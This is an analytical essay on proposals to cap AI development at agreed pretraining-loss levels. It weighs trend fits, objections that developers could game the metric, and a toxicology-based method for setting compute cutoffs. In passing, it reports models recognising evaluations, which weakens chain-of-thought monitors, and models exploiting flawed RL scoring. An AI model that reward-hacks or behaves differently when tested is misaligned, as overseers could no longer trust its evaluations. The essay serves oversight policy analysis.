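OpenAI measures loss on source code from its internal codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019 and has measured it on internal code since GPT-3.5. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on an earlier OpenAI discussion, explains that OpenAI uses this code because the company knows it isn't public, so a model can't have memorised it from the internet.

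The losses and abilities in the table below come from Pachocki's essay, as summarised in KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The third column converts each loss L into e^(−L), the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gave to the correct next token. This assumes that the losses use natural logarithms. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses natural logarithms to explain OpenAI's chart.

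| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
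| Forecast | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | further "transformative" abilities, not named |

Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks because models soon reach the top scores on tests of specific tasks, while OpenAI has used the same kind of loss measurement for years. He also argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, and that this will remain true no matter how much of the research AI does.

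The urgency comes from recent results in mathematics. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open math problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep pace.

Under the proposal, developers would stop at the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone, then agree on the next limit. One example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Pachocki expects these monitors and other current checks to become less reliable as loss falls, partly because models will more often recognise that someone is testing them.

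Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The limits would also use "other measurements", which he doesn't specify. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman repeated the call for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Neither essay names an outside body to check the measurements.

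### Which ability arrives at which loss

A limit at a particular loss makes sense if dangerous abilities tend to appear at about that loss. Each row of the table is based on one or a few models, and people identified the abilities only after using the models. We can conclude from a single model at most that an ability appears somewhere between that model's loss and the loss of the last model without it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 0.08 apart in loss, the same distance as from 0.76 to the far end of Pachocki's forecast.

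Post-training makes these boundaries even less clear. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out about eighteen months after GPT-4 and had nearly the same loss, 0.904. It was much better at mathematics and programming because reinforcement learning had taught it to reason at length before answering. A 2023 list of what models can do at a loss of 0.91 would have left out most of what o1 could do, and a list made today for a loss of 0.76 may be just as incomplete.

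The mathematical results might also have been possible at a higher loss. OpenAI's newer models differ from its older ones in pretraining, reinforcement learning and the amount of computation they can use for each answer, and 13 models are too few to separate these causes. OpenAI could separate them more directly by giving several base models with different losses the same post-training and testing which of them solve the problems. This experiment would be expensive, but it would test the assumption that the whole proposal depends on.

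Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the comment. Pachocki's forecast doesn't specify them either. He writes that he doesn't know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them today. Almost any impressive advance would therefore seem to confirm the forecast. The forecast is a good reason to test models broadly as they approach that range, but not a reason to put a limit at 0.70 instead of 0.72 or 0.66.

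### Two lines through 13 models

The choice of limit also depends on how soon developers will reach it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted OpenAI's losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines. The first line falls by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. The second starts in February 2026 and falls by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model, so it uses at most 13 points.

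If the two lines meet at the break, the fit is

L(t) = L₀ − b₁·(t − T) up to date T, and L₀ − b₂·(t − T) after it

The two-line fit has four parameters: the date of the break T, the loss at the break L₀, and the two slopes b₁ and b₂. If the lines need not meet, it has five. With four parameters, thirteen points would leave nine degrees of freedom, more than in the five-run example. However, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.2 all came out before the break, so at most six models determine the steeper slope, and they cover only about nine months.

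Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, because a single line is the special case in which both slopes are equal. A commenter in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion of a different METR graph, noted that the extra freedom could serve only to match the last point exactly. Searching for the best break date makes random scatter even more likely to look like a change in slope.

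Scatter can't easily explain a change this large, though. GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 all have losses between about 0.876 and 0.91. The newer model's loss of 0.76 is below that range by more than three times the range's width. Something changed in 2026, either in the models or in the measurement, but the new rate is much less certain.

The earlier slope is also a rough average. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than the first line drops in three years, then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The ratio between the two slopes depends on how one fits this step and plateau, and METR now puts the acceleration at roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

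The next table shows how long it would take to reach Pachocki's range from a loss of 0.76. The rows for four and ten times multiply the earlier slope of 0.022 by those factors. The row for the average since GPT-4 uses the fall in loss from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in November 2026.

| Assumed rate | Fall in loss per year | Months to reach 0.70 | Months to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's slope before February 2026 | 0.022 | 33 | 44 |
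| Average since GPT-4 | 0.04 | 18 | 24 |
| Four times the earlier slope | 0.088 | 8 | 11 |
| METR's slope since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 | 6 |
| Ten times the earlier slope | 0.22 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose developers need two years to build a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, and they agree on a limit of 0.70. At METR's recent slope, they would reach the limit in five months and have to wait another nineteen. At the earlier slope, they would have the new monitor nine months before they reached the limit, so the limit would not delay them. Companies deciding whether to sign would want to know which of these outcomes to expect.

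### A trend over time is not a scaling fit

METR's lines have dates on the horizontal axis, while a scaling fit has compute. A scaling fit describes how loss changes when a developer uses the same recipe for a larger run. A trend over time also includes recipe changes, growing budgets and decisions about when to train and release models. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 a year later. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models, according to The Rupture Brief. A pause like that flattens the trend over time without changing how loss depends on compute.

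The straight line can't continue for long either. If compute grows by the same factor g every year and the recipe stays fixed, the loss above its floor is multiplied by g^(−α) each year, so the loss falls by less each year. A line falling by 0.156 a year from 0.76 would reach zero in about five years, but the loss can't be zero on text that isn't fully predictable.

Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where the floor is for OpenAI's code, and that small improvements near it would be large advances. If the exponent on compute is 0.1 and the floor is 0.30, going from 0.76 to 0.70 cuts the loss above the floor from 0.46 to 0.40, which takes about 4 times as much compute. If the floor is instead 0.60, the same step cuts the loss above the floor from 0.16 to 0.10, which takes about 110 times as much. (In a real fit, a higher floor would usually come with a steeper exponent, which would bring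 these two figures closer together.) Equal reductions in loss can therefore take very different amounts of compute, and developers who planned a series of limits 0.05 apart wouldn't know how much progress each one allowed.

Raschka would like the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. It would show how much of the recent fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. A regulator could also use it to estimate how much hardware a developer would need to reach a given limit.

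### Why loss fell faster in 2026

One explanation is that research has sped up because AI systems now do more of it. If so, the steep slope could continue or get steeper, and developers might reach 0.70 within months. This explanation makes Pachocki's proposal most urgent, since he worries about that kind of acceleration.

Another explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, recalls that Greg Brockman described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and use computing power that had grown in the meantime. Five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large run. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but calls it the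 null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. If it is right, the steep slope is temporary, and the average since GPT-4 is a better guide to the next few years.

Anthropic's losses give some support to this account. METR finds that they also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and suggests that this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. If research had sped up generally, the change would probably have been about as clear at both companies. Delayed scaling at OpenAI would produce a sharp break there and a milder one elsewhere. Both explanations could be true, though, and faster research may account for the change at Anthropic.

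The break could also come partly from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that the graph's shape is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the set of held-out code is small. It also raises a possible problem with tokenization, because GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the new method used 3% fewer tokens for the same code, the loss per token would be about 0.03 higher for the same total loss. That is more than a year's progress at the earlier slope, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, it could have hidden some improvement between 2023 and 2025.

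A change in the training data could have a similar effect in the other direction. A developer that adds more code to the mix will lower its loss on code more than its loss on other text. OpenAI could test for this by publishing the same models' losses on several kinds of text.

METR compared the losses with two measures of capability, the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and an index of its own, and neither shows a matching break in early 2026. In a December 5 note described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest a reason. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a reasoning model writes many tokens before it answers. Models can get better at using those tokens while their loss hardly changes.

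Under this explanation, OpenAI's progress came more from better use of output tokens before 2026 and more from better prediction in 2026. Both raise benchmark scores, so the indexes could rise steadily even as the source of the improvement changed. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis and says its notes receive less review than its reports.

Capability trends did speed up, but at other times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of posts that began in 2024, found that OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. On the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a single straight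 line fit best. A limit based on loss alone would have reflected almost none of OpenAI's acceleration in 2024.

Delayed scaling combined with the METR note's explanation fits these observations best. The pretraining losses of OpenAI's next few models should test this account. If OpenAI was catching up, the decline in loss will slow towards 0.04 a year as the company uses up the accumulated research and hardware. The unreleased model that METR left out has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decline had not stopped by November.

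### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss curve. He agreed that developers need shared measures, and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit: it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and a limit could push them towards riskier training.

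The figures below support the first objection. They come from Kaplan's article by way of oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although its loss was only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than GPT-4o but scored just 10 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Scores also rose at nearly equal losses across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, from 130 to 133 to 140.

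Kaplan chose these examples to make a point, and they come from a period when reinforcement learning was new and developers were scaling it up quickly. Loss and capability do move together over a wider range. Anthropic's unreleased model from November has a much lower loss than the company's earlier models and a significantly higher capability score than its best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A large fall in loss is therefore good evidence that a model is more capable, but a model may still be more capable even if its loss hasn't changed.

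Pachocki had already conceded that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its loss. His proposed limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", could account for this improvement, so the disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give loss. He hasn't said what the other measurements would be.

### Making the number look worse

A loss limit would reward companies for making their models look worse on a test, when they usually want them to look as good as possible. Kaplan argues that a developer could raise its measured loss by changing its training setup or the format of the evaluation, without making the model any weaker. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports his view that avoiding the limit this way would cost almost nothing.

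A developer could, for example, leave most of the computer code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage. If the rule measured loss at the end of pretraining, the model would seem poor at predicting code, even though the final model might program as well as one pretrained on that code. Rules could define the stages more carefully, but developers often reorganise training, and each new arrangement would again raise the question of when to measure loss.

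Even honest measurements aren't comparable yet, because each company uses its own code. According to Kaplan, readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

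Suppose two equally good models have the same total loss on a file, 190 nats. One company's method splits the file into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 325, so their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.58. OpenAI's new mathematics began at 0.76, while 0.58 is far below the range where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the file, as Magic did when it compared its models with others, removes this difference.

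Developers would also need a common set of text to measure loss on. It would have to stay secret, because a developer that trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. Under a limit, that error would count against the developer, but it would make the measurements useless for everyone else. Measuring each company's loss on its own private code would avoid leaks, but the results couldn't be compared across companies.

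### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Kaplan's third objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments that score its attempts, and it can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and Kaplan cites evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

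Reinforcement learning wouldn't be a perfect substitute for pretraining. Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning may give it one score after a long attempt. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that this sparser feedback reduces what a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. But a small amount of the right information can still greatly improve a model, as the gap between GPT-4o and o1 shows.

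Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast models would keep improving under a limit on loss. Ivanov looked at reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, because outsiders can measure the loss of their base models. The ECI score of models with the same loss rose 52% as fast as the score of the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether loss was measured on code, web text or a mixture of other training data.

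If this holds for the leading companies, two years of progress under a limit would add as much capability as about one year without it (8 to 18 months across the interval). Ivanov concludes that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The true slowdown would probably be smaller, because the developers of the open models in the study were free to improve pretraining, and under a limit they would move people and computing power into post-training. Ivanov doesn't know how well the estimate transfers to closed models, particularly under a limit.

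A fixed loss limit would therefore grow looser every year, much as a fixed compute cutoff does. Developers would have to lift it when they reached a milestone and tighten it when post-training improved, but the proposal provides only for lifting it. Halving the pace could still help a lot. If monitoring research takes two years, developers could do it while capabilities advanced by roughly as much as they would in one year without the limit.

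### Loss or compute as a yardstick

Loss has one clear advantage over compute in that it reflects better pretraining methods. At a fixed level of compute, models improve through both better pretraining and better post-training, whereas at a fixed loss they can improve only through what happens after pretraining. Measuring loss would also register the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. In a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone because so much recent progress has come from efficiency.

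A limit on loss also uses scaling fits in the direction in which they work best, because a developer only has to forecast the loss of its own next run. Marin's forecasts for its larger Delphi models were off by about 0.7% on average. At a loss of 0.70, that is an error of about 0.005, less than a tenth of the gap between 0.70 and 0.76. A developer with an equally good ladder could tell in advance whether a run was likely to cross the limit, without knowing the floor precisely, and could stop the run if the forecast turned out wrong.

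Outsiders can check compute far more easily than loss, because only someone with access to the base model can measure its loss. A developer could also appear to meet a loss limit by reporting the loss of one model and keeping a better one secret.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. His article also raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. They could measure each base model's loss per byte on text that no developer had seen, which would remove the differences in tokenization and in each company's choice of code. They would still have to make sure each company had shown them its strongest model.

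## Exposure limits from a few doses, and rules for an AI cutoff

Toxicologists have long set safety limits from curves fitted to a few points. They give a chemical to groups of animals at several doses, fit a curve to the harm it causes, and use the curve to estimate how much people can safely take in each day. The benchmark dose method, which they prefer, accounts for uncertainty in the curve and builds a margin into the limit. A regulator could use parts of this method to set a compute cutoff.

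### The benchmark dose method

The older approach starts from the highest dose at which a study's animals showed no statistically significant harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) explains the weakness of this. If none of 10 animals falls ill, the true rate of illness at that dose could be as high as 31%. If none of 50 falls ill, it could be as high as 7%. A small study is more likely to miss harm, so it tends to produce a laxer limit.

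The benchmark dose method starts from a small, measurable amount of harm, called the benchmark response. For harms that each animal either has or doesn't have, such as a tumour, EPA's standard figure for comparing chemicals is an extra risk of 10%:

extra risk = (p(d) − p(0)) / (1 − p(0))

Here p(d) is the share of animals affected at dose d, and p(0) is the share affected without any exposure. If 20% of unexposed animals have the tumour, an extra risk of 10% means that 28% of exposed animals have it. Assessors use 10% because it is about the smallest increase that most animal studies can detect, so they don't have to extend the curve beyond the data. Nobody proposes it as an acceptable risk for people.

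The assessor then fits several curves and discards those that fit badly. If the rest give similar answers, EPA chooses among them with a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. If the answers differ but are still usable, the assessor may take the lowest. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) instead averages 16 curves, giving more weight to those that fit better. Each curve has four parameters, so the guidance requires at least four dose groups, including one with no exposure, unless the assessor has outside information about some of the parameters.

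The benchmark dose is the dose at which the curve reaches the benchmark response. In the guide to its fitting software, EPA describes it as a range rather than a fixed number. Assessors base the exposure limit on the lower end of that range, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit. A better study narrows the range and raises its lower end, so a company that wants a lenient exposure limit has a reason to collect more data.

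The last step is to divide by uncertainty factors, which allow for things the curve can't show, such as differences between animals and people or effects no study has looked for.

### From a mouse study to a safe daily dose

Chemical companies developed the GenX chemicals to replace PFOA, an older chemical used to make non-stick coatings. In two mouse studies of GenX, the highest dose without observed harm was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, according to NC DEQ, North Carolina's environmental regulator. At higher doses the mice had liver damage, including dying cells.

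EPA based its safe daily doses on one of these studies, a 2010 test of effects on reproduction and development. The mice received 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 5 milligrams per kilogram per day, so the fitted curves had only four points. The later steps in the table are in nanograms (millionths of a milligram).

| Step | Dose (nanograms per kilogram per day) |
|---|---|
| Lower limit for a 10% extra risk of liver damage in mice | 90,000 |
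| Equivalent dose for a person | 10,000 |
| Divided by 300, for shorter exposure | 30 |
| Divided by 3,000, for lifetime exposure | 3 |

The factor of 300 is the product of 10 for differences among people, 3 for remaining differences between mice and people, and 10 for gaps in the research. The safe dose for lifetime exposure includes another factor of 10 because the mouse study was short. EPA (2023) notes that the two safe doses are based on the same evidence of harm and differ only in the length of exposure they cover.

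The uncertainty factors affect the result far more than the choice of curve does, and they depend heavily on judgement. EPA's 2018 draft put the lifetime figure at 80 nanograms, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *US EPA publishes final toxicity assessment for GenX chemicals*. The final figure of 3 nanograms is about 27 times lower, mostly because EPA increased the uncertainty factors. EPA (2021) had asked outside reviewers whether new information about effects on reproduction and development justified a larger factor for gaps in the research.

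### Where the comparison breaks down

Toxicologists begin with doses that cause harm and work down to the much lower doses that people encounter, without relying on the fitted curve to get there. For most harms other than cancer they divide by fixed factors, and for many cancers they draw a straight line from the lower limit down to the background rate. A regulator who fits a curve to small AI models starts with models that have caused no harm and has to rely on the curve for the whole extrapolation to larger ones.

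More and colleagues recommend choosing a benchmark response within the range of the observed responses, to avoid extrapolation. When the benchmark response is too far outside that range, the EPA advises against using the fitted curves and suggests collecting more data. In the earlier five-run example, the regulator's target loss was far below every measured loss, at 100,000 times the compute of the largest run. A toxicologist following this guidance would probably refuse to set a limit from those runs.

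Toxicologists can also repeat a study, or add a dose between two others, at a cost that doesn't grow with the dose. On a scaling ladder, each tenfold increase in compute makes a training run cost ten times as much. A GenX molecule stays the same from year to year, while developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. Companies can also change how they train a model in order to stay below a cutoff.

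### A lower limit for the five-run cutoff

A regulator who has to choose a number anyway can still use a lower confidence limit instead of the best estimate. The best estimate from the five runs was 10^26 FLOP, with a 95% range of 1.9 × 10^25 to 8.6 × 10^26. That range leaves 2.5% on each side. A toxicologist would leave 5% on the lower side only, which means finding the compute x at which

ŷ(x) − y_target = t·s·√(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

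As before, ŷ is the fitted line for the logarithm of excess loss, x is the logarithm of compute, and s is the scatter. The left side is how far the line is above the target, and the right side is the margin of error at that point. With three degrees of freedom, the one-sided 95% multiplier t is 2.35. The solution is x = 25.45, or 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3.5 times lower than the best estimate.

To measure uncertainty, More and colleagues divide the upper limit of a 90% interval by its lower limit, with 5% left out on each side. For the five runs, the upper limit is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and the ratio is 16.

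But the lower limit of 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP accounts only for scatter in the five runs and treats the floor of 1.70 as known. A curve with a floor of 1.50 matches all five runs to within 0.006, less than the scatter, and reaches the target loss at 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of that limit. The true curve might also not be a power law.

Toxicologists would cover the other errors with uncertainty factors, but AI regulators have no agreed set of them. One candidate is the safety buffer of about a factor of ten that Heim and Koessler suggest to allow for later improvements in post-training. It would lower the cutoff here to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who also used this buffer to cover an uncertain floor would be counting the same margin twice.

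### Choosing the margin by its costs

Toxicologists use 95% mostly by convention, and the EPA calls it "a convenient choice". A regulator could instead choose the margin by comparing the harm from the two mistakes. Koessler and colleagues describe this choice in general terms for limits on risk. They would accept more false alarms, and so a wider safety margin, when the harm is severe and irreversible. Their examples include a Dutch nuclear rule under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

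Let T be the true cutoff and c the one the regulator chooses, both measured as base-10 logarithms of compute. If c is above T, the rule misses dangerous models, and the loss is m for each power of ten between T and c. If c is below T, the rule burdens harmless models, and the loss is b for each power of ten. F(c) is the probability that T is below c.

Suppose the regulator considers raising c by a very small step. If the true cutoff is already below c, which has probability F(c), the step makes the error worse and adds m times the length of the step to the cost. Otherwise, the step reduces the error and saves b times its length. The regulator should keep raising c until the expected cost of another step equals the expected saving:

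m·F(c) = b·(1 − F(c)), so F(c) = b/(m + b)

If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as burdening a harmless one, then F(c) = 1/10, so the cutoff should be at the 10th percentile, where there is a 10% chance that the true value is lower. The table applies this rule to the five runs, again with a known floor.

| Cost of missing a dangerous model, relative to burdening a harmless one | Percentile | Cutoff (FLOP) |
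|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 10^26 |
| 3 | 25th | 6.5 × 10^25 |
| 9 | 10th | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 19 | 5th | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 99 | 1st | 1.1 × 10^25 |

A regulator who uses the ordinary 95% lower limit is therefore acting as if a missed danger were 19 times as bad as a needless burden.

The rule needs a probability for each possible value of the true cutoff, which a standard confidence interval doesn't strictly provide. This is one reason a regulator might prefer the Bayesian method that More and colleagues adopted in 2022. It starts with a probability distribution for each unknown and updates it with the data. If the fit is a straight line and the starting distributions are very vague, it gives the same percentiles as the table.

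The harm from a misplaced cutoff probably doesn't grow evenly with the size of the error, though assuming so is convenient. Developers train more small models than large ones, so lowering the cutoff by another power of ten probably burdens more models than the previous step did, which would move the best cutoff up. A cutoff that is much too high misses the most capable models, which could do the most damage, and this would move the best cutoff down.

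Uncertainty about the floor matters more than either. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the floor is 1.50 and an 80% chance that it is 1.70. If the floor is 1.50, the true cutoff is equally likely to be above or below 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That alone gives a 10% chance that the true cutoff is below this figure, so at a cost ratio of nine the regulator should set the cutoff there. This doubt about the floor lowers the regulator's cutoff by a factor of 29, while raising the cost ratio from 9 to 99 lowers it by a factor of less than 4. Regulators should therefore put more effort into finding the floor than into debating the exact cost ratio.

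### Opening the fit to outside checks

First, someone else must be able to repeat the calculation. EPA asks assessors to report the data, the reasons for choosing each study and response, the fitted parameters, the gap between the curve and each data point, and a plot with error bars. More and colleagues quote the World Health Organization's advice that the source code of fitting software should be public. Li and colleagues drew up a similar checklist for scaling fits. With the runs and the code, outsiders could have run a better optimiser and found much sooner that the one used to fit the Chinchilla law had failed.

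If a developer publishes its losses at each size, competitors can see how efficient its training recipe is. The developer could instead send the runs to the regulator in confidence, but then only the regulator's staff would be checking for mistakes.

A developer should also register its forecast before the large run begins, as OpenAI has proposed and Marin already does. Companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that a result is acceptable, which Koessler and colleagues give as a reason to fix risk limits in advance.

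They also warn that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One of their remedies is to have different people estimate each part of a risk. A regulator could adapt this to scaling fits by giving the runs to analysts who don't know where the cutoff is. Registration also makes it awkward for developers to change their methods partway through a run, because if the result then differs from the forecast, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the change caused the difference.

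### Testing the curve before relying on it

An intermediate run can show that a fitted curve is wrong while there is still time to move the cutoff. Marin tested its Delphi curve on intermediate runs. EPA similarly prefers studies that include a dose whose response is close to the benchmark response.

In the five-run example, the curves with floors of 1.50 and 1.70 are almost indistinguishable up to 10^21 FLOP, but at 10^23 FLOP they predict losses of 1.870 and 1.913. The scatter at that size would be about 0.005, so one run could convincingly rule out the lower floor. That run would cost a thousandth as much as one at 10^26 FLOP. A company about to train at 10^26 FLOP can easily afford it, but a university group or a small regulator may not be able to.

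Forecasters should report the whole band of near-optimal fits, as Mlodozeniec and Frei did for published ladders. When several acceptable curves in that band disagree, EPA's practice suggests using the one that gives the lowest limit. The European guidance recommends averaging the curves instead, which is less sensitive to a single odd curve. But the average depends on which curves the analyst includes, and More and colleagues note that averaging works well only if at least one of them fits well. Curves that fit the small runs equally well would also get similar weights, even if their predictions differed by a factor of 100 at the scale of the cutoff.

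Reporting a band takes more computation than reporting one curve. It also requires a tolerance, which is how much worse than the best fit a curve can be and still count. A developer could choose a strict tolerance to make the band look narrow, so the regulator should set it before seeing the runs and base it on the scatter between repeated runs of the same size.

### Margins, triggers and harmless models

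The obvious objection to these margins is that they burden harmless models. Heim and Koessler accept that a cutoff below the leading models is the most likely to cover models that turn out to be safe. They add that this burdens regulators as well as companies, because regulators have to check the extra reports.

A moderate margin adds fairly little burden. Kumar and Manning forecast about twice as many models above 10^25 FLOP as above 10^26 at the end of 2028. If the number of models covered rises steadily as the cutoff falls from 10^26 to 10^25, a cutoff of 4.1 × 10^25 would cover roughly a third more models than one of 10^26. Developers can also shrink the margin by supplying better data, just as a chemical company can by paying for a larger study.

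This reply fails when the margin is very wide. A cutoff of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP would cover many models far behind the leading ones, only because nobody had estimated the floor precisely. In that case the regulator should follow EPA's advice to collect more data, and leave the fit out of the rule until it has them.

How much the burden matters also depends on what the rule requires. If crossing the cutoff only triggers reports and tests, a false alarm imposes little burden. The cost ratio might then be 19 or more, which puts the cutoff at or below 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If crossing it stops training, a false alarm could block valuable work, and a ratio of 3 would put the cutoff at 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The margin is then smaller, and the rule depends more on the fit being right.

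A regulator should therefore be more willing to use a fit to set a trigger than to set a limit. This agrees with Heim and Koessler's view of compute as a first filter. But a trigger doesn't stop anything by itself, so it protects the public only if the tests that follow can detect a dangerous model and someone has the power to act on the results.

### A date for doing it again

Any margin shrinks as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the best estimate of 10^26 FLOP falls to 4.1 × 10^25 in about six months. A cutoff set at the 10th percentile would then have no margin left, so in this example California's yearly reviews would come too late.

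Heim and Koessler would let officials adjust even a cutoff that already moves automatically as officials learn more about which models are dangerous. A rule that bases its cutoff on a scaling fit could set a review date and require new training runs with current methods, because refitting the old runs would miss any improvement in methods since then.

Frequent reviews make planning harder for developers, whose largest runs take months, and give companies more chances to lobby for a higher figure. Toxicologists limit the work of reviewing by giving priority to cases where exposure is closest to the limit. When More and colleagues updated the European method, they didn't ask for a general review of older limits, particularly where exposure was clearly below the limit, for example by more than a factor of ten. An AI regulator could similarly postpone a review while every developer's planned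 runs are well below the cutoff, provided the gap is wide enough to allow for the improvement in methods expected before the next review.
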